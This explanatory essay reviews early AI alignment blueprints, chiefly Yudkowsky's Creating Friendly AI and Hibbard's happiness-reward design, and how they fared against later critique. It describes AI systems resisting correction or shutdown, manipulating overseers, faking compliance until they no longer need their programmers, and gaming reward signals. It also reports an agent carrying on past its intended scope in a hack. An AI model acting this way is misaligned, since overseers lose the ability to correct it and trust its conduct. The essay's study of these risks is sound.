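# How Confident Early Alignment Blueprints Have Held Up Against Later Critique

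## What an alignment blueprint claims, and how to judge whether it held up

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. An alignment blueprint is a published design or research programme that its authors say would produce such a system if carried out. Researchers have published blueprints since at least 2001, some with great confidence. The eight cases below date from 2001 to 2024, and each has drawn enough criticism for its claims to be compared with later findings.

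In 1951, Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that might take control. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines that learn can outpace the people who built them, and that people should make sure the aim they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the field to that line. The phrase "AI alignment" appeared only around 2016, according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, and has since come to cover three different aims: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that does not make society worse, and AI that does not take over.

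Most blueprints address the last of these, which affects how to weigh the evidence. Reducing a chatbot's false statements makes it more reliable, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object because it makes the system more capable. A better-behaved chatbot is therefore some evidence about a blueprint for superhuman AI, but probably less than it seems.

### Why the designs came before the machines

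Wiener argued for starting work on safety features before anyone knows how to build the machine, because machines may act faster than people can understand them. Even if people can in principle understand any machine they make, they can't prevent a disaster if that understanding comes after the machine has finished its task.

Yudkowsky's reason in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was more drastic. He thought the most likely future was one in which an AI improved its own design and far surpassed human intelligence, perhaps in weeks or hours. Designers would then have no chance to fix mistakes in a second version, so he told them to plan on the assumption that they had to "get it right the first time."

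When ordinary software misbehaves, someone stops it and edits it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) later observed in *Corrigibility* that this may fail once an AI can plan around its operators. An AI that judges every future by its present goals will disfavor a future in which people have replaced those goals, so it has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it different goals. Fallenstein allowed that superintelligent AI might be decades away, but told Marquart (2017), in *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, that it was "prudent" to begin.

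Early researchers had to guess what the machine would look like, so many blueprints rest on a key assumption about it, meaning a premise without which the argument for safety fails. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* is the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit, formerly the Singularity Institute, that published *Creating Friendly AI*. It acknowledged that little was known about how such systems would work, so MIRI's researchers concentrated on formal theory that might apply whatever the details.

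### Four terms

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. If the number is bottles produced, the factory will, without any malfunction, keep making them after the market is full, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Because outcomes are uncertain, theorists usually have the AI maximise expected utility. For each available action, the AI multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

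Reward is the score developers use to train a learning system. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the example of developers who reward a system for answers that users approve of, then discover after release that it flatters users. Reward differs from a utility function, which a system consults when choosing what to do. Reward acts on the system from outside, during training, and the trained system may pursue something that was merely correlated with high scores.

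Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct, change or shut it down. A corrigible robot lawnmower, for example, stops when its owner presses the red button and has not learned to stay where nobody can reach the button. Soares and colleagues also require that a corrigible AI must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair its safety measures if they break or at least report the failure, and must make sure that any AI it builds is corrigible too.

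A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A specification for a lift might require that the doors stay shut unless the car is level with a floor. Engineers can check whether a lift meets this requirement, but a lift whose doors never open also meets it. Soares and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the solutions met the letter of the specification by turning tracks on the circuit board into a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers.

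### From written goals to trained networks

Early authors expected people to write an AI's goals by hand, or at least to hand-design the mechanism that would hold them. Today's leading systems are instead neural networks that developers train on human text and then adjust using rewards. This change comes up in every later case.

Yudkowsky dismissed "endless lists of proscriptions" and expected an AI to learn much of its moral content by questioning its programmers. He wanted people to design by hand the structure that would make the AI seek out that content. Fourteen years later, the model in *Corrigibility* still began with programmers who hold a utility function, a flawed first attempt to specify their own goals, and who can combine it with another function as they see fit. Some early programs also learned. The draughts programs that Wiener described revised their strategy from records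 of past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, but people had chosen the factors they weighed.

Nobody types a utility function into a modern AI system at any stage of its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how such systems are trained. A neural network is a set of layered processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. Post-training then refines the result, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the reward may come from human feedback or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers may write down principles, as Anthropic does for its Claude models, but these shape training and are not commands that the system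 executes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, repeats a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a language model picks one word over another.

This is a problem for any blueprint that tells designers to install a particular goal, since they have no obvious place to put it. It is also a problem for some of the pessimists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that in 2019, when the dominant method was trial and error in simulated worlds, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Pre-training on human writing has largely answered that question. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in the article, says the resulting AI "understands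 human values fairly innately now".

A system can understand an intention and still not act on it. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". In this instance, a critic in 2001 who feared that a machine would know what people meant and carry on regardless was closer to the truth than one who feared that it would not know.

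The newer way of building AI has also given researchers more than one try so far. Leike, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that successive Claude models released between May and November 2025 did steadily better in automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. He calls these audits "very imperfect" but the best measure available. He also says that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Hubinger makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks pre-training is unlikely to create a misaligned agent by itself, but that heavy use of reward on long tasks that involve influencing the world might well do so. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they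 become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. Some premises of the old arguments seem to have failed while others still hold, so each argument has to be checked separately.

### Four claims that a blueprint can make

People who argue about whether a blueprint "works" are often arguing about different claims. There are at least four: that a theorem holds in a mathematical model, that the model fits real AI, that someone can build the design, and that someone will build it in time.

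*Corrigibility* describes a shutdown problem in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then acts again. The agent is scored on its ordinary task if the button is not pressed, and gets a fixed score for shutting down if it is. Soares and colleagues proved that when this fixed score is too low, the agent does better overall by giving up some score to prevent the button from being pressed, and that when it is too high, the agent does better by giving up some score to get the button pressed.

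In an example with invented numbers, the ordinary task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but loses one point on the task either way.

| Score for shutting down | Expected score if it behaves normally | If it hinders the press | If it provokes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
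| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Normal behaviour is the agent's best option only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on. In the bottom row, the agent might do something alarming to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. These results follow from the definitions, so no experiment on a language model could overturn them.

The paper is careful about whether its model fits real AI. It calls its assumption that programmers could define safe shutdown "unrealistic", and says that no one is expected to attach literal buttons to real agents by these techniques. Wiener had seen the same gap between model and real machines in 1960. The mathematical theory of games describes perfect play and works for noughts and crosses, but it did not describe the machines that were winning at draughts.

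An impossibility theorem defeats a blueprint only if the blueprint depends on the general guarantee that the theorem rules out. Großmann collects several impossibility results, including a proof that for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm. He grants that the general results on verification concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to check.

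A blueprint can give a clear and valuable account of what a safe AI would be like without providing a method for building one. Soares and colleagues listed five properties that a utility function should have to solve the shutdown problem, but said they knew of no function with all five. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* still found little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

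The claim authors most often leave unstated is that their design will be ready in time. A design could pass every technical test and still arrive after the systems it was meant for. Leike says that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," and he worries that automated research could speed up AI so much that little time remains. Timing also depends on people who never read the blueprint. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that safe AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation.

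### Reading confidence and reaching a verdict

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true. Judging it requires knowing how confident the authors were, which is better established from their own words, hedges included, than from their reputation or later retellings. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Writing in 2025 about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, Amodei said he "would bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. He also said that Anthropic had a "goal" of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The first is a forecast and the second a target, so a critic who quoted only the second would make him look much surer of the early date than he was.

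Hindsight can also distort how we judge a blueprint. Großmann borrows a rule from negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time rather than by how it turned out. He applies it to AI systems, but it suits their designers equally well. Nobody in 2001 could have been expected to foresee language models trained on much of the internet. An author may still have been overconfident, though, if the evidence available in 2001 gave little reason to believe the assumption that later failed. Whether the design itself has held up depends on everything learned up to 2026.

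Each case ends with one of five verdicts on the design:

- Refuted: a flaw defeats it.
- Narrowed: it holds, but under stricter conditions than its authors first gave.
- Superseded: its author replaced it with something else.
- Abandoned: work on it stopped.
- Untested: no decisive test has yet taken place.

These categories are not a ranking. Work can stop because the money ran out or the staff left, which is little evidence of whether the idea was sound. An untested design may be excellent or hopeless, and quite a few will stay untested at least until the kind of AI they were written for exists. The categories also overlap, because an author who replaces a design has often found a flaw in it. In those cases, it matters what the flaw was and who found it first.

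The eight cases are prominent proposals that attracted detailed criticism. Because they are not a random sample of alignment research, the share that failed does not show how often such ideas fail in general. They exclude obscure proposals that nobody criticized and modest ones that quietly became ordinary engineering.

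## Creating Friendly AI (2001): a goal system meant to correct its designers' mistakes

The Singularity Institute released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book of nearly 300 pages, on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky, who wrote it, expected to be the lead researcher when the Institute began coding its own AI, and the book set out how to make such an AI safe. He used "Friendly", with a capital F, to describe an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. This definition ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is stupid or misinformed.

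Yudkowsky thought it "nearly certain" that programmers would make mistakes, so the AI had to be able to recover from them. He thought getting an AI to learn what Friendliness requires was probably the hardest part in absolute terms, but that anyone able to build a dangerous AI would already have solved most of it. The problem specific to Friendly AI was making the AI want to learn, and most of his design is an attempt to solve it.

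### One goal at the top

In this design Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, or top goal. The AI wants other things only because it predicts they will lead to Friendliness. It pursues self-improvement, for instance, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. If it came to believe that some improvement wouldn't help, it would stop wanting that improvement, without needing a rule to overrule it. Yudkowsky called this a cleanly causal goal system because one can describe it entirely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs about what leads to what.

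His illustration is an AI whose goal is to cause a loud noise and which has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. During a thunderstorm it detects that noises follow flashes of light, and assigns an 80% probability to the flashes causing them. If they do, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. A noise is worth 100 points, so flashing the monitor is worth about 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points, minus 1 point for doing it.

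The AI flashes the monitor and nothing happens. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 80, and the flash fails to make a noise in only 4 of those. The hypothesis is false in the other 20, where the flash always fails. The AI's confidence therefore drops to 4 in 24, or 17%. By the same arithmetic, a second failure lowers it to about 1%, and another flash is then not worth losing 1 point. The AI gives up without anything like pain or frustration, and without anyone having to correct it.

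Experience can correct a mistaken means but not a mistaken supergoal, because the AI has no higher goal to check the supergoal against.

### Treating the goal as a guess

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop people from changing them. Soares and his colleagues took up this problem in 2015. In the example in Creating Friendly AI, an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three if it refuses, but only two if it consents.

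Yudkowsky illustrates this with a dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. He protests that he meant something else, but the AI can't see how revising its goals would help it make copies. Adding a goal of satisfying the programmer doesn't help, because the AI then offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied.

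Yudkowsky proposed external reference semantics as the remedy. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as its best guess about something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does. It takes whatever they type as evidence about that thing, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

He worked through the effect of a single correction, using invented numbers. Let X be some policy, such as carrying out every request a user makes. The AI starts out 90% sure that X is Friendly. Its expectations about what its programmer would say in each case divide 100,000 possible worlds as follows.

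| What the programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is unFriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 0.14% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 99.90% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 4.76% |

If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", only the 9,009 worlds in the middle row remain possible. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the AI's probability that its idea of the supergoal was wrong rises from 10% to 99.90% (9,000 ÷ 9,009). Silence counts as very slight approval, which Yudkowsky noted as an unintended consequence.

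The result depends mostly on the small number in the middle row: the AI expects its programmer to condemn a good policy only once in 10,000 cases. If it expected that mistake in 5% of cases, the programmer's statement would raise its probability that X is not Friendly to only 67%. At 15%, that probability would reach only 40%, and the AI would still think X more likely to be Friendly than not. The key assumption is therefore that the AI has good reason to trust its programmers and continues to trust them.

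At first that trust also comes from the programmers, who tell the AI that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but thought it harmless as long as the claim was true, since the AI could test it. If one in five of the statements that programmers label 99% certain turned out to be false, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%. He worried more about deliberate lies, because an AI that caught its programmers in one might doubt everything they had told it, including their assurances of honesty. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, even to make a safety rule sound firmer.

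An AI that reasons like this has a motive to keep listening to its programmers. In one of his examples, an AI unsure whether Friendliness means X or Y has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50% chance if it doesn't. It would lose that advantage if it cut off the programmers' keyboard. The AI accepts correction because it might be wrong, so it doesn't need a separate instruction to do so.

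Yudkowsky did not think uncertainty was enough. If designers merely attach adjustable numbers to a list of goals, the AI may come to treat whatever adjusts the numbers as its real goal. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. He also recognized that a superintelligence might predict every sentence its programmers could type, and so learn almost nothing from reading them. Later researchers formalized both goal uncertainty and this limit on what an AI can learn from its programmers.

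### Learning the reasons, and then questioning the design

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn its programmers' verdicts and also the causes of those verdicts, which he called shapers. An AI that learns only the verdicts is badly placed to judge a new case or to notice when its programmers have made a mistake.

Suppose someone proposes that a Friendly AI should give half as much weight to people whose surnames begin with P, on the grounds that they are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. Most people would refuse because they believe in moral equality, and that belief rests on a more general expectation that special treatment needs a special justification. Both principles are shapers. The statement about mimes is a factual claim, and presumably false. If a programmer had accepted the proposal because of it, an AI that understood this could keep the programmer's principles, discard the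 false claim and reach the conclusion the programmer should have reached.

Programmers may also feel sure that something is bad without knowing all their reasons. They could mark it as an anchor to tell the AI that a valid reason may exist that nobody has stated yet. If their stated argument failed, the AI would look for a better one before dropping the prohibition.

Tracing these causes back far enough should lead away from any particular programmer's opinions. Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers, which were traits that almost everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. Friendliness would rest on the first two. He expected that when the AI superimposed everyone's motives, the selfish ones would cancel out because they favour different people, while the altruistic ones would reinforce one another. He offered no data for this.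 A prejudice that most people shared would presumably be reinforced too, unless some deeper shaper marked it as a mistake.

Causal validity semantics extends this treatment from the AI's goals to its whole design. An AI that is typing "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen will normally delete the q, because the q wasn't part of its plan. It should treat flaws in its own design the same way. Its code came from its programmers' intentions, so it should see a typing error, a flipped bit or a badly conceived goal system as something that kept them from building what they intended, and repair it. This applies even to causal validity semantics itself. If the programmers said that they should never have given it to the AI, the AI would ideally agree and rewrite itself.

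To do this, the AI needs some way of telling legitimate causes from stray ones. Yudkowsky started from the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. He then saw that if one traces the causes back far enough, there are no valid ones to begin with. He proposed letting the AI's principles as a whole judge each principle, including that rule. "I confess that I'm still slightly shaky on this part," he wrote, though he was counting on this layer to correct the AI's mistakes in all the others.

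### How sure he was

Yudkowsky wrote, in italics, that an AI with this structure and enough Friendliness content could deal correctly with every moral or philosophical question that a person could. He immediately added that he had reached this conclusion only around April 2001, that it was "still very tentative", and that he wouldn't be surprised if it needed correction. He thought it would be more reliable in a year or two, when people were building research versions.

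Creating Friendly AI later goes further, claiming that "as best I can tell from the current theory," a Friendly AI could handle, learn to handle or at worst admit that it couldn't handle any possibility that humans can understand. The examples range from the moral value of death to fairies in the garden. It is hard to say what would count against this claim, because an AI that gave up on every difficult question would satisfy it as long as it said so. The claim also assumes the hardest part, which is getting an AI to recognize what it can't handle.

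Yudkowsky's boldest forecast was that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done" by comparison. If so, a careless competitor would gain little speed by skipping the work.

He made an exception to the ten-to-one estimate, which assumed that computing power would be sufficient for AI but not superabundant. With superabundant computing power, developers could find a working AI by directed evolution, without designing one, and Friendliness could then become the largest drain on programmers' time. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's networks, is not evolution, but it is also an automatic search that uses huge amounts of computing to find something nobody designed. The exception is therefore probably a better guide to the present than the estimate. Nobody has built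 the hand-designed AI that the estimate was about, but as a forecast of how much work safety would take in practice it has done badly, since Leike could still write in 2026 that alignment was not solved.

Yudkowsky did not quite claim to have solved the problem. He wrote that he wasn't calling the book inadequate, but that he expected to improve it with time and experience. He also recommended a cruder backup for early systems, which he called a "makeshift safeguard." If an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, a counter should halt self-improvement once 50,000 have gone unreviewed and shut the system down at 51,000. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, a message published when the Institute released its guidelines, he said that he was choosing the actions with the best chance available, not necessarily because he forecast "a large probability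 of success".

That is consistent with thinking that the whole enterprise would probably fail, and he gave government interference as one reason to expect trouble. He was considerably more confident in the design itself, though he had only a long theoretical argument for it, with no working program and no proof.

### Hibbard's critique

The most systematic early criticism came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had his own proposal for an AI that valued human happiness. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) made four objections to the book and its shorter accompanying guidelines.

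One of Hibbard's criticisms was that the key terms had no rigorous definition. Under the guidelines, the AI had to respect its "programmers' intentions" and work out what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken". Hibbard found no standards behind these words, which left their meaning to the programmers or the AI. A wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

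Yudkowsky had deliberately left the definitions open, since an AI with a fixed definition would be stuck with its programmers' mistakes. Defenders similarly argued that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. If that is right, the outcome depends entirely on the values the AI starts with. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the book, writing that the AI needs some correct Friendliness content to find the rest. Hibbard's objection seems only to restate a known gap, but the gap was real and nobody filled it in 2001.

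A related objection was that only a superintelligence could apply the definition of Friendliness. To separate what all humans share from what is personal, the AI would have to know most people's minds in great detail. Until then, it would learn under values its programmers had picked. The book offers an interim rule of thumb that the AI should respect what individuals want and not cause them involuntary pain, death or alteration, but this is hardly the rigorous standard Hibbard was asking for. Yudkowsky had seen the danger too, and wrote that knowledge of shapers might still be "basically useless" when an AI first became able to improve itself explosively.

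Hibbard also argued that Bayesian reasoning can't produce intelligence by itself. He considered learning from experience and reward fundamental, because a mind has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit for a later success. This criticism is partly unfair, since the book says repeatedly that concepts must grow out of sensory experience. But the two men did disagree about reward. The thunderstorm example is meant to show that Bayesian updating can do most of what pleasure and pain do in humans. Developers now use reward heavily in post-training, so on this point Hibbard was closer to how AI turned out. Neither of them, however, described a system that gets most of its knowledge by predicting text.

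Hibbard's remaining objection, which he put first, was about politics. Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right, and he expected Congress to pass something like Asimov's laws of robotics. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which could force people who didn't understand the idea to produce code that only looked modular. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned them, not the researchers, would choose their values, which would be profit and power. He argued that only a public movement and government regulation could stop them.

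Yudkowsky (2003) replied on the same mailing lists the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and the argument continued for weeks. On 26 May he issued a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied three days later that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. He didn't claim to have all the answers on how to regulate, but he did write a draft regulation at the Institute's request.

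That was a fair challenge to somebody proposing a law, but it doesn't address Hibbard's claim about ownership. He has been proved right on that point, since large companies build the leading systems and decide what to train into them. The exchange did not settle whether regulation would have made those systems safer.

Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) found that the Institute's next proposal had removed the undefined terms but still discounted politics.

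### What Yudkowsky took back

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about his own past errors. He criticized himself harshly in them, but mostly for what he believed in 1997.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, describes an argument he once found compelling. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life has a meaning, it is probably too hard for humans to discover, so they should build a superintelligence to discover it. He had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. By 2001 he had moved away from this view. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions that he spent a year or two relying on the possibility of an objective morality, but treats it as only one possibility among others.

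In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes coming to see intelligence as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and that could steer towards anything. He then realized that his 1997 goal system would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He criticizes his 2001 self more mildly, for recommending Friendliness as a precaution without being convinced that a superintelligence really could turn everything within reach into paperclips.

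The criticism that applies most directly to 2001 concerns Yudkowsky's attitude. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that even after he took up Friendly AI, "I didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He had careful arguments for pressing ahead without full knowledge, but in late 2002 he decided he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code.

None of these posts mentions external reference semantics, shapers, anchors or causal validity, but two remarks bear on them. *My Naturalistic Awakening* lists some ideas that stop making sense once one pictures a process that simply steers the future, including an AI "realizing that its goals aren't what the programmers really meant". This nearly describes causal validity semantics. The remark shows how much the 2001 proposal depends on somebody first successfully building in a concern for what the programmers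 meant. It doesn't refute the proposal, because an AI built that way could have this concern, and the 2001 book never claimed that it would arise in every mind.

The other remark is a lesson he draws in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." He was criticizing his 1997 self, but the 2001 design relied on an interim understanding being good enough, as long as the AI could improve on it. He doesn't say in the posts whether he still thought that could work, whether selfish motives would really cancel out, or whether he still believed the ten-to-one estimate.

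His other disavowals are broader and even less specific. A commenter called Tiiba quoted him as telling readers on his homepage to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and asked which ideas he had found to be wrong and what had replaced them. Another reader's answer covered only the old belief that a superintelligence would do the right thing of its own accord.

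### What is left of the design

*Creating Friendly AI* argued that an AI certain of its goal will resist correction, and proposed making the AI uncertain about its goal and having it treat human corrections as evidence. Both the argument and the proposal have lasted. Researchers who returned to the proposal 15 years later had better mathematics and ran into problems of their own, but it remains a serious idea.

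The distinction between learning and wanting to learn has also held up. Pre-training has given language models a good grasp of what people mean, which covers much of the learning. The OpenAI agent that noted it was going beyond its intended scope, and then carried on, understood this but failed at what Yudkowsky called structure.

His warning against reading human motives into machines needs more qualification. In an example from the Alignment Forum's summary of the book, an AI under attack might never think of hitting back, because retaliation evolved in certain animals and nobody would have programmed it into the AI. This reasoning was sound for a mind that people write from scratch. But a network trained on human writing has absorbed many descriptions of revenge, ambition and loyalty, and it can reproduce such behaviour even though nobody programmed it. It would still be a mistake to assume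 that an AI must want power because people do.

Most of the mechanisms that Creating Friendly AI proposed are irrelevant to trained networks. Yudkowsky thought that developers could add external reference semantics to any existing AI with a "declarative goal system", meaning one that holds its goals as explicit statements. Today's models don't store goals this way, so they have no supergoal to label as uncertain, no entry for how far to trust the programmers, and no source code in which they could look up their own values and trace them back to somebody's intentions. Developers can train a model to ask questions and accept corrections, but they can't set the figure of 9 in 100,000 that produced the good result in the Bayesian example.

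*Creating Friendly AI* has been superseded. Yudkowsky replaced its design with a new theory in 2004, and in a 2006 message quoted by Hibbard (2006), he called a different text "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI." The book's central mechanism is also untested, because nobody has built the kind of AI it was written for. Its hedges were sincere, and some were exactly where they were needed, but they had little effect on what Yudkowsky planned to do. He called his main conclusion very tentative, yet until late 2002 he was still preparing to build a superintelligence based on it.

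## Hibbard's design (2001): an AI rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, the critic of *Creating Friendly AI*, published a rival design the same year in a three-page column in *Computer Graphics*. He proposed making superintelligent machines safe by rewarding them when people are happy.

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) begins by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted instead to build safety into the values the machine learns from.

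Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the trained recognizer into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. The powerful machine would become more likely to repeat actions that made people look happy and less likely to repeat those that made them look unhappy. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and those predictions would count as reward too.

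Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He therefore suggested modelling the machine's values on a mother's love, because a mother values each child and attends to the one who needs it most. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own.

Hibbard hedged some of his predictions. He thought intelligent machines would likely arrive "within about 100 years", and wrote that they would "hopefully" be happy themselves. He was certain about others, such as that a superintelligent machine would be "a nearly infallible stock market investor". He also didn't hedge his central claim that we can design these machines so that "their primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans", though he had no experiment or mathematical argument to support it.

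### Tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether an AI with this reward and enough power would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. If the recognizer counted each picture as a happy person, no other action would earn the AI as much reward.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a story about the US Army. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post, he admitted that he had never traced the story to a source and that it might not be true. In the story, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. On the Pentagon's own photographs, however, it did no better than chance. All the researchers' tank pictures came from cloudy days and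 all the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

The point doesn't depend on the story. A picture made of four black or white pixels has 16 possible versions, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those versions into "smile" and "not a smile". If a trainer labels ten of them, 64 rules still fit every label but differ on the other six pictures. For realistic photographs, the number of rules that fit the labels is far larger. Which one the AI learns depends on how it generalizes, and nothing in the pictures shows which one the trainer intended.

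More training might correct a bad rule, but only if the bad cases come up during it. A young AI can't make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that once it can make them, "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by the enormous number of faces it has made.

Yudkowsky also had an objection that applies even if the AI learns exactly what a smile is. Smiles are a reliable signal of happiness as long as pleasing people is the easiest way to make them smile. An AI that could control human bodies would have easier ways. Yudkowsky wrote that it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. Recognising smiles more accurately would not prevent this, because the AI is optimising for smiles rather than the happiness they signal.

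One reader of the post argued that the problem was worse. The few smiles a weak AI could get from its programmers would be worth almost nothing to it compared with those it could produce later, so its main reason to please the programmers would be to keep them from interfering until it no longer needed them.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought this was a caricature. He had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. In his most confident statement of the exchange, on 5 June 2006, he predicted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would outperform people and "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smiley faces.

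In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that reinforcement learning is a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and that the failure of one algorithm is not evidence against the framework. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart, as could an ordinary neural network. But telling them apart doesn't settle whether both belong in the category "smile", and he said that even a network the size of a planet would have made the tank mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. This answers the charge of contradiction. Hibbard had offered no algorithm that avoids the problem, and saying that some algorithm will avoid it is a weak argument that his framework is safe.

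Hibbard gave a better answer on 15 June. He argued that people mostly agree about how to classify things, because otherwise they could not understand each other, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He thought there was a "very clear" consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

He had already built this idea into a revised design in 2004. One set of learning processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognized. Hibbard now rejected hard-wiring the first set, which would keep learning as the world changed.

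Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since agreement is a signal too. Instead of molecular faces, the AI could make molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The revision is also circular. The agreement was supposed to come from the humans the AI currently recognizes, so the recognizer would help decide whose corrections it received. If it counted the loudspeakers as people, their output would count as confirmation that it was right.

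Hibbard asked critics to test his design more fairly by granting six conditions, including that the AI recognizes emotions as well as any human, weighs unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and scores a dead person as maximally unhappy so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic." That was too dismissive, because some of the conditions do prevent particular disasters. But none stops the AI from manufacturing the signal it is rewarded for.

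By the end of the exchange, Hibbard was much less confident. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build the 2001 design. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he said "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

Yudkowsky was overconfident too. He could show that many bad rules fit the training data, but not how likely a real learning system is to learn one of them. He still argued to Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, not just that it might.

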